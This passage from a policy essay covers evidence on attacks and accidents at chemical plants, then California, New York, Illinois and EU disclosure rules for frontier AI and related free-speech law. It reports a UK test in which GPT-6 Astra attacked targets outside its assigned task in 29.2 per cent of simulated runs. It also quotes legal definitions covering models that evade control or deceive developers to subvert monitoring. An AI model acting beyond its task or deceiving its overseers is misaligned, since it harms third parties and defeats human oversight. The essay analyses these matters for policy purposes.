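The researchers had enough detail to study the methods used in 26 attacks in that sector. Eleven involved explosive devices, six were armed assaults, five were arson, three used vehicle bombs and one used rockets. Storage areas were attractive targets partly because they are often visible from outside the fence. One of the vehicle bombers worked for a subcontractor and had permission to enter the plant, and so had little need of a national database.

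In *Analysis of events involving the intentional release of hazardous substances* (2021), Iaiani, Casson Moreno and colleagues found that insiders had carried out several successful attacks. At chemical and petrochemical sites, the most common methods were cyberattacks and improvised explosives.

EPA credits the 2021 research with documenting 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. EPA reads the database as containing no terrorist event at a North American process plant after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. Elsewhere in its 2026 proposal, EPA claims more broadly that the industries it now regulates had suffered no intentional events of any kind since the 1970s. The narrower claim is safer because Casson Moreno and colleagues found that cyberattacks and vandalism, both intentional, were the main threats in the United States, though not all of these incidents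 happened at chemical plants.

EPA also says the studies it cited show that public information did not contribute to intentional crimes. Casson Moreno and colleagues recorded where each attack happened, how the attackers carried it out and what damage it did, but not what the attackers had read beforehand, so they did not test this claim. The main findings of Iaiani and colleagues likewise concern methods, targets and outcomes.

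The catalogues also depend on whether attacks are reported. The number of recorded events rose after 1998, and Casson Moreno and colleagues attribute this partly to a European directive that required companies to report major accidents. They suspect that many thefts go unreported. A plot that police stop before anyone reaches the plant may not appear in the catalogues.

In an earlier study that looked only at terrorism, *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical "Chemical" Infrastructure*, Ackerman, Bale and Moran (2004) searched a catalogue of 1,874 incidents involving critical infrastructure between 1933 and 2004 and found very few at chemical targets. Some of those attackers seem to have been more interested in the company than in the hazard, so a list of plants ranked by how many people a gas cloud could reach would have been no use to them. Bombers struck Bayer sites in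 Uruguay, Peru, Belgium and West Germany, and in 1985 a group bombed a Union Carbide battery plant in Australia in revenge for Bhopal.

Even this short list includes doubtful cases. The 1990 Arco Chemical explosion is listed because a militant group claimed responsibility for it, although it was an accident. Ackerman and colleagues warned that so few cases made it hard to draw conclusions, and that al-Qaeda's interest in chemical facilities might mean the pattern was changing.

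### What the lack of attacks can show

In February 2026, EPA said it knew of no new data linking disclosure with more crime or intentional releases. That could mean that disclosure is safe or that withholding the worst-case scenarios has worked, and it is not possible to tell which from the record.

EPA has never posted the scenarios, so attacks cannot be compared between periods with and without publication. If terrorists attacked no North American process plant in the 1980s and 1990s, the 1999 Act cannot be the reason, because it came at the end of that period. The years since may have been quiet because of the Act, because of the security plans that chemical facilities had to prepare after the attacks of 11 September 2001, or because few terrorists wanted to attack a chemical plant.

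The other reason is that attacks are too rare for us to learn much from a few years without one. Suppose attacks happen independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, and there were none in 40 years. The probability of seeing none is e^(−40*r*), which falls below 5 per cent once *r* exceeds about 0.075, or one attack every 13 years on average. Such a record would therefore make frequent attacks unlikely, but it would be compatible with an attack every 20 or 50 years. That risk would still matter if one attack could kill thousands of people.

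If publication doubled the rate from 0.075 to 0.15 attacks a year, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of a year without an attack. EPA's Public Data Tool was online for about a year and did not include the worst-case distances, so the lack of attacks in that time is almost no evidence about the effect of publishing those distances.

Comparing states that publish their own off-site data with states that don't would not help much either, because there would be almost no attacks to count.

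Police files on failed plots would be more useful. Investigators can find out which plants a group considered, what it read about them, and whether it gave up on a target because it could not find enough information. The aggregation argument would be stronger if plotters regularly struggled to compare targets, and weaker if they chose plants they already knew. The files would overrepresent careless groups, which are easier to catch, but they would still show how some attackers use information.

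### Are accidents rising or falling?

Accidents are much more common than attacks, but the main counts show different trends. EPA uses the accidents that facilities report under its Risk Management Program. *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026), by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), uses reports that companies send to the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) under a rule that followed a lawsuit by PEER and its allies. PEER opposes EPA's 2026 proposal.

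| Source and count | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA: accidents at facilities under its rules | 147 in 2014 | 81 in 2023 | down 45% |
| PEER: all releases reported to CSB | 83 in 2021 | 131 in 2025 | up 58% |
| PEER: accidents with injuries or deaths reported to CSB | 60 in 2021 | 89 in 2025 | up 48% |

The last row supports the claim that accidents causing injury or death rose by nearly half. A rise from 60 accidents to 89 would rarely happen by chance, so something probably changed, though it may have been how accidents are reported. Figures vary slightly between accounts, and Chemistry World's *Is industry getting more or less safe?* gives 133 releases for 2025 instead of 131.

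CSB's rule took effect on 23 March 2020, so 2021 was its first full calendar year, and some companies may not have known about it yet. If more of them later learned to report, the count would rise even without more accidents. According to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*, CSB received 46 reports in the three months ending in November 2025, about a third of the year's total. The other months of 2025 still averaged more than nine releases each, compared with about seven a month in 2021, so the autumn surge explains only part of the rise.

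The reports also miss some harm. Companies have eight hours to report a release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage, although PEER gives the limit as four hours. PEER points out that companies don't have to update the report, so a worker who dies a week later may still be recorded as injured. They also don't have to report an evacuation if no chemical escaped.

In May 2026 a chemical tank in Garden Grove, California, overheated and threatened to explode, and more than 40,000 people had to evacuate. A near miss of that size could be missing from CSB's data if the tank did not rupture. Coming Clean's *Serious chemical accidents are rising in the U.S* reports that a coalition tracking accidents through the news found about twice as many as CSB between 2021 and 2025. By mid-2026 the coalition had counted 1,463 incidents, or about five a week, according to The New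 Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks*. News-based counts are biased too, because reporters are more likely to notice a fire near a city than a leak at a remote plant.

Under-reporting distorts the trend in accidents only if the share that companies report changes, which is more likely in the early years of a rule. If companies reported half of all accidents every year, the total would be too low but the percentage change would be right.

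The number of accidents EPA counts has fallen partly because there are fewer facilities. The rate also fell by about 41 per cent, from 11.9 accidents per thousand registered facilities in 2014 to 7.0 in 2023. But EPA counts only accidents that involve its listed chemicals in covered processes. Earthjustice notes that CSB has investigated fatal releases at facilities that EPA's programme did not cover or that were not reporting to EPA. EPA evidently knows that some facilities fail to report, since it asked for comments on whether to treat the ones it catches as higher-risk.

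The difference in coverage helps explain how the two counts could diverge in the same year. Bloomberg Law's *Rise in Chemical Accidents Should Augment Safety Board Response* (2024) put reports of releases at an all-time high in fiscal 2023, while EPA's count for calendar 2023 was well below its 2014 level. EPA's series also ends in 2023, so it doesn't include the increase PEER found between 2024 and 2025, when accidents with injuries or deaths rose from 73 to 89.

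The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* reported testimony from the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, that its members had a record low number of unplanned releases in 2024, down 22 per cent since 2017. The companies reported the figure themselves, and it covers only the association's members.

These totals don't measure severity. Coming Clean cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of CSB data that found 48 deaths in 2025, almost double the number in 2024. A single disaster can greatly change a year's death count. In May 2026, a tank failure at a mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 workers. Property damage is just as uneven. The Chemical Safety Board (2026) published reports on 13 incidents that together caused two deaths and ten serious injuries but more than $1 billion in damage.

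### Why the trends do not test the rules

EPA argues that the fall in its count shows many facilities already had successful prevention programmes. PEER cites the rise in CSB's count as a reason to keep the 2024 rule. Neither trend can show the effect of the disputed requirements, because facilities do not have to comply with most of them until May 2027. The 2026 proposal also cannot have caused the rise by changing legal duties, because the rise ended in 2025.

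The trends are also weak evidence about the effects of disclosure. EPA kept its whole database of plans off the Internet until 2024, so its accident count fell while public access was poor. Accidents can therefore fall without easy public access to the plans, though they might have fallen faster with it.

Equipment ages, plants open and close, and production rises and falls from year to year. PEER itself blames ageing equipment for part of the danger and notes that most American refineries date from before 1985. Comparing accident counts before and after a rule change attributes the effects of all these changes to the rule.

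A better test would introduce a requirement at some facilities before others and compare the two groups over the same years, using the same definition of an accident. EPA could do this with its Public Data Tool by first restoring it in a randomly chosen half of the country's counties. Facilities in the remaining counties would show what would have happened without the tool.

Even that test would need roughly nine years to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if disclosure prevented a fifth of accidents. At the 2023 rate, each half of the country's facilities would have about 40 accidents a year, so the difference between them would be about eight a year, which chance could easily hide. New Jersey's programme could not settle the argument over safer technology because there were too few accidents there as well. A shorter test could look for changes in what companies do, such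 as how much of a chemical they store.

### Does publicity change what companies do?

EPA's main evidence that disclosure affects companies is that publicly reported toxic emissions fell, which is another before-and-after comparison. To separate the effect of publicity from the effects of new pollution laws, cheaper equipment and changes in production, a study would need to compare the reporting plants with similar plants that did not have to report, such as those just below the reporting threshold.

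Convincing evidence on emissions would not settle the question of worst-case scenarios. Cutting emissions reduces a harm that happens every year, whereas a company that reduces its worst-case distance may only be moving the danger elsewhere. If the invented frozen-food warehouse halved its stock of ammonia and refilled its smaller tank twice as often, its reported distance would fall, but there would be twice as many deliveries during which the tank could overfill. A study that measured only the worst-case distance would show an improvement even if accidents became more frequent.

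Researchers approved under the 1999 Act could use the scenarios that facilities refile every five years to study whether disclosure affects chemical stocks and accidents. They could track both at plants whose scenarios became public and at similar plants whose scenarios stayed restricted. Plants whose owners chose to publish would make a poor test, because owners with good safety records have less to fear from publicity. Plants in a state that published its own data would make a better test, because the state made the choice rather than the owners.

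Such a study would also have to follow facilities that leave the programme by dropping just below the threshold, or it might count their exits as large reductions in hazard.

### Preparedness and house prices

There is more direct evidence on whether information helps people prepare. EPA cites a systematic review by Carter, Drury and Amlot (2020) as evidence that communities are better prepared when they know where facilities are and what could go wrong. The review covers how to engage the public with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents before they happen. Boyce and colleagues (2025) updated it in a preprint. According to EPA, they found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training increased engagement and response.

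This evidence supports telling residents something, but it is weaker support for a website, because someone who finds a chemical's name online has not been trained in what to do. People also do not always act as they intend in an emergency. A parent who knows that the advice is to stay indoors may still drive to the school. If intensive training works best, a local drill might help more people than a longer list of chemicals, although residents will see no reason to attend a drill unless they know that a hazard exists.

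For its 2017 rule, EPA cited two studies indicating that information about local chemical inventories makes nearby property markets more efficient and helps communities allocate emergency resources better. If house prices change when such information comes out, some buyers have evidently noticed it and care about it. But a lower price does not make a home safer, and the families who already own the homes bear the loss. The studies concerned inventories, so they do not show how buyers would react to learning that a gas cloud could reach the house.

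The most useful test of preparedness would come after a real release. Researchers could ask residents whether they received a warning, how quickly they closed their windows or left, and whether they needed medical care, then compare people who had the information beforehand with similar people who did not. Unless EPA repeals it first, the 2024 rule may allow such a comparison from May 2027, between people just inside its six-mile limit and people just beyond it. Researchers would first have to check how many residents had asked a facility for information, because the rule only gives them the right to ask.

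## What AI developers must write, report and publish about dangerous capabilities

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on what AI developers must disclose about catastrophic risks. As of early October 2026, only California's is in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois delays some duties until 2028. All three use the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet them.

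These arrangements all use tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail about the same hazard. The developer keeps some records, sends others to a government agency or an auditor, and publishes the rest.

### The models and risks California covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

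The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
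- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers helping a person make a biological weapon, but it may not cover helping a person break into a hospital's computers, because the second item applies only when no human meaningfully oversees the attack. A developer could find that its model helps skilled criminals work much faster and still argue that the finding falls outside the law.

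The law also excludes risk from information that people can already get in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A model that repeats a textbook passage would fall under this exclusion, but one that gathers scattered facts into a single set of instructions might not, since nobody has published the facts in that form.

### What California makes developers publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, the precautions it takes as a result, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from using its models internally. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The company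 must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two developers could get the same result on the same test and only one might report that its model had crossed a threshold. Each company must comply with the framework it publishes. This makes the framework's promises binding, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

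A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can put all this in a system card, the document that developers customarily publish about a new model's testing and safety.

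The law requires only summaries, so a developer does not have to publish its test questions, scoring methods or the model's answers. The duty to publish applies only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore give a dangerous model to outside testers without publishing anything about it, and it never has to publish a report if it does not deploy the model.

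### What California receives in confidence

Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need to know.

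This is the main way the state might learn of a dangerous-capability finding before a model's release, but it covers only risks from internal use. Those would include the risk that a model writing software for its developer gets around the company's controls. It does not clearly cover a finding that criminals could misuse the model once they had access, so officials may first read about that danger in the public report.

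Developers must also report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

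The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A poor test result does not count as an incident, and neither do many real events. For example, a developer would not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model did not deceive the developer.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

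California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law because, according to the Legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Because there are so few large developers, readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved, so the office might describe it only in general terms.

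Employees can also give the state information. A developer may not prevent staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. The section does not extend the same protection to an employee who takes a concern to a newspaper.

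### Redactions and penalties

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years.

No official has to approve a redaction, and SB 53 does not require the developer to file the full version with the state. The Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that the published version was inadequate. Redacting a paragraph for public safety is clearly justified when it would help someone make a weapon. The trade secret ground is broader, and a company could use it to withhold a test method whose disclosure would embarrass the company more than it would help a competitor. The developer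 must explain its redactions, which offers some protection against this, but it writes the explanation itself.

Developers also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This rule covers the unredacted parts of a report and anything else a company says on the subject, including at a press conference.

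The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that omits its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now closely follows California's law. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident,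 its grounds for redaction and its five-year retention rule all match California's.

New York is stricter on several points. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and that period can start once they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so putting off a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

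A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers must file a statement there identifying their owners and contacts. The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, while California's sharing clause does not mention the summaries. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's final law has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections.

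Illinois requires both. The governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual independent audit as the main step beyond California and New York. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 72-hour deadline and the same maximum penalties as New York's law, but its duties start at different times:

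- 1 January 2027: the general effective date, given in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the date from which large developers must have a disclosure statement on file
- 1 January 2028: the published framework and the annual audit
- 1 January 2029: the deadline for the state's first annual report

The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it appears to apply from the start of 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires them to have a framework.

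The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. It may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, much as federal reading rooms do for worst-case scenarios. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

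A private auditor will therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law, who get a redacted report even if they ask for access. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but no clause requires the developer to hand it over.

The law firm Akerman argues that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks, and that the Illinois audit is meant to provide one. This is largely right, although a California employee who knows of a violation can report it. The audit checks whether a company complies with the Act's framework and disclosure duties, but not whether its thresholds are sensible, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

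Both states appear to have made drafting errors in their confidentiality rules. New York's exemption covers internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under section 30, but its whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A court would probably read the exemptions as the legislatures evidently intended, but until one does, someone requesting these records has an argument for release.

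### The European code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Additional duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

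The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers only providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. They also commit to a framework for keeping the risks from their models acceptable.

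A signatory sends its framework to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, together with a report on each covered model. That report includes the company's evaluation results and random samples of the test inputs and the model's outputs. Signatories publish summaries of both documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

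California requires every large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment at deployment, but the state does not routinely collect the evidence behind it. The European code gives the regulator much of that evidence but requires publication only under certain conditions. European officials are therefore better placed than Californian ones to judge whether a company has interpreted its tests fairly, while the public can rely more on the California rules.

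The code's deadlines for a first report of a serious incident range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. For the largest companies, 3 per cent of turnover is far more than the maximum penalty for a single violation in any of the three states.

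### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws but cannot repeal them. As of early October 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have displaced any of the three laws, though developers could still challenge them, for example as compelled speech.

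SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. All three states would also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state designates one. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

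### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations.

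SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to wait until release before publishing its assessment. The earlier statement gave the owners of vulnerable computer systems 27 days' notice that a more capable tool for finding weaknesses might be coming. It did not identify which of their systems were at risk, but a hospital, for example, could use the time to install overdue security updates.

OpenAI also gave different users different versions of the model. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version for general release refuses advanced cyber requests.

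The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These were software supply-chain attacks, which aim to reach victims through software they rely on.

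These percentages are useful to the public and of little practical help to an attacker, because they do not identify a weakness in any real system. But they are hard to interpret alone. A rate of 29.2 per cent would be more alarming if the simulated targets had defences like those of a well-run bank than if they had almost none. Explaining the test in enough detail to show how strong the defences were could make the publication more like a set of instructions. An outside body that has seen the details can report its conclusion without releasing them, but readers then have to trust its judgement.

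The finding also illustrates the gap in California's definition. The simulated attacks resemble the autonomous conduct that SB 53 covers, since nobody had asked for them. Help that Astra might give a human hacker would fit the definition less easily, even though OpenAI restricts cyber requests partly because of what users might ask for.

### Claude Mythos 5 and biological weapons

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could give them substantial help beyond what they already have. Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

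Both statements can be true, because a model might save a capable group months of work on a known weapon without enabling the group to create a new one. Publishing both was more informative than reporting only that the model had stayed below the threshold, because readers can see how much danger Anthropic thinks is possible below the threshold and argue that it is too high.

Outsiders cannot easily check which side of the threshold the model falls on. They would need to see the questions Anthropic asked, the model's answers and the standard for judging them, and publishing a correct answer to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous could itself be dangerous. The case for withholding details is stronger here than in cybersecurity, where a company can often fix a weakness after somebody reports it, because there is no equally easy way to make people immune to a disease.

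Anthropic's conclusion about its own threshold also does not determine how California law would classify the risk. Under SB 53, the test is whether a model could give expert-level help with a weapon and contribute materially to mass casualties, even if the weapon is not novel. A large developer must summarise its assessment whether or not the model crossed a threshold, so it cannot publish only the reassuring results.

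### Who sees each kind of record

The table shows the minimum access under the three state laws and, for companies that sign it, the EU code. The Illinois audit entries apply from 2028. Raw transcripts are full records of what a model was asked and what it did during a test.

| Record | Inside the developer | Government or auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text, with redacted parts kept for five years | EU AI Office receives it; Illinois auditor sees the unredacted version | Published with redactions in the three states; EU summary if necessary |
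| Test method | Full details | EU AI Office receives a description; Illinois auditor sees what the audit reasonably requires | Summary of the assessment |
| Result | Full results | EU AI Office receives them; the states receive confidential summaries on internal use | Summary at or before deployment in the three states; EU summary if necessary |
| Raw transcripts | Whatever the developer keeps | EU AI Office receives samples; Illinois auditor sees what the audit reasonably requires | No duty to publish |
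| Incident | Full investigation records | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and two to 15 days under the EU code | Anonymised annual information from the states |

Developers often do more than this. For example, OpenAI announced its concern about Astra before release, and both companies invite outside testers.

The three state laws are weakest on raw test transcripts, which none of them expressly requires a developer to keep. Their five-year retention rule covers information that a developer redacts from a published document, and a transcript that was never part of the document is not a redaction. An Illinois auditor may ask to see transcripts, but the company may no longer have them. If a model later contributed to an attack, investigators would have the company's summary of its tests but might be unable to check whether it was accurate.

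## Whether these duties burden freedom of speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak. Companies can invoke it, so a developer could object that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, compels it to discuss the dangers of its own product. As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided such a challenge to the California, New York or Illinois law. However, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has decided several challenges to laws that make companies report on risks, most recently on 9 November.

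The outcome of a free-speech challenge may depend on what the government requires or forbids. It can require a company to analyse a hazard, send the results to an agency in confidence, or publish them. It can also forbid somebody to release them. One statute may do several of these things, and a court can uphold part of it and block the rest.

### The tests courts apply

Many laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring, for example, also requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities unless their law schools gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. A school might have to send e-mails announcing the recruiters' visits, but the Court considered that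 speech "plainly incidental" to the regulation of conduct. Courts generally uphold such a law if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

A law aimed at speech itself faces one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out for legislators:

| Test | Speech it applies to | What the government must show |
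|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Speech that a law requires or forbids because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* rule | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

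Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* rule, so the two sides usually fight hardest over which test applies.

Commercial speech usually means speech that does no more than propose a sale or other transaction. In close cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Process hazard analyses don't fit this description well, because companies don't write them to attract customers. If writing one counts as speech, a court could apply its strictest test to an ordinary safety rule. The government therefore has good reason to argue that the analysis is part of regulated conduct.

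### The limits of the *Zauderer* rule

The rule takes its name from an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for leaving this out.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the rule's limits. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that this was probably unconstitutional because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

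The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed clinics disclose that they had no licence. This was a plain fact about the clinic, but California had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice and required some clinics to print it in as many as 13 languages. A disclosure law can therefore fail even when the required statement is true. A state defending an AI law would need evidence that the danger is real and that publishing the information does some good.

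The government can point to another passage in *NIFLA*, where the Court said it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". Later decisions have not settled how much disagreement makes a safety warning controversial. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the Ninth Circuit in 2019 upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones, despite disagreement over the danger. Courts have since blocked warnings that acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate might cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about how likely AI models are to help cause a catastrophe, so a test score would be easier to defend as uncontroversial than a statement that the model is dangerous.

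A minority of judges would confine the *Zauderer* rule to laws that correct misleading advertising. Other courts have applied it to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

### Hazard analysis as regulated conduct

A government lawyer defending OSHA's PSM standard would argue that it regulates how companies run dangerous processes. The government may bar a company from filling a tank with ammonia until someone has checked what could go wrong, just as it may require a pressure test. Engineers can hardly check a complicated process as a team without writing anything down, and an inspector needs a record to confirm that they checked it.

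The standard also links the writing to physical work, such as training operators to follow the procedures, and does not dictate the team's conclusions. On this view, a hazard analysis is no more a compelled message than an aircraft's maintenance log.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gives this argument some support. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court accepted that this burdened adults, who have a right to see the material, but treated the burden as incidental to keeping the material from children. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the requirement. A court could similarly treat the burden of having to write a hazard analysis as incidental to preventing explosions.

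However, the age check did not make the websites express anything. The same Texas law also required them to display warnings about the effects of pornography. A lower court had blocked that requirement as compelled speech, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the case.

The conduct argument is weaker for the AI laws. OSHA's standard covers valves, welding and training as well as documents. SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing a dangerous model or set a level of capability that triggers precautions, and most of its duties involve writing something and giving it to someone. A law that required developers to test a model and correct specified faults before release would be more like the chemical rules, and its paperwork would be easier to defend as incidental to regulating conduct.

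### Decades without a ruling

No published decision appears to address a First Amendment challenge to OSHA's standard, EPA's Risk Management Program or the 1999 Act. Industry has fought the safety rules for decades over their cost, scope and supporting evidence, but apparently not on free speech grounds.

This long acceptance helps the government less than a judgment would. Courts decide only the questions brought to them, and companies may have had practical reasons not to bring this one. Many already had safety programmes, and a lawsuit could have cost more than the analysis. A higher court's judgment would bind lower courts and show which facts mattered. Without one, a company that OSHA fines next year could still raise the objection.

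OSHA and EPA also wrote their original rules long before *NIFLA*. The rules' age may count in their favour, given what the Court said about long-accepted safety warnings, but this argument helps SB 53 much less because it took effect in 2026.

### Two laws the Ninth Circuit blocked

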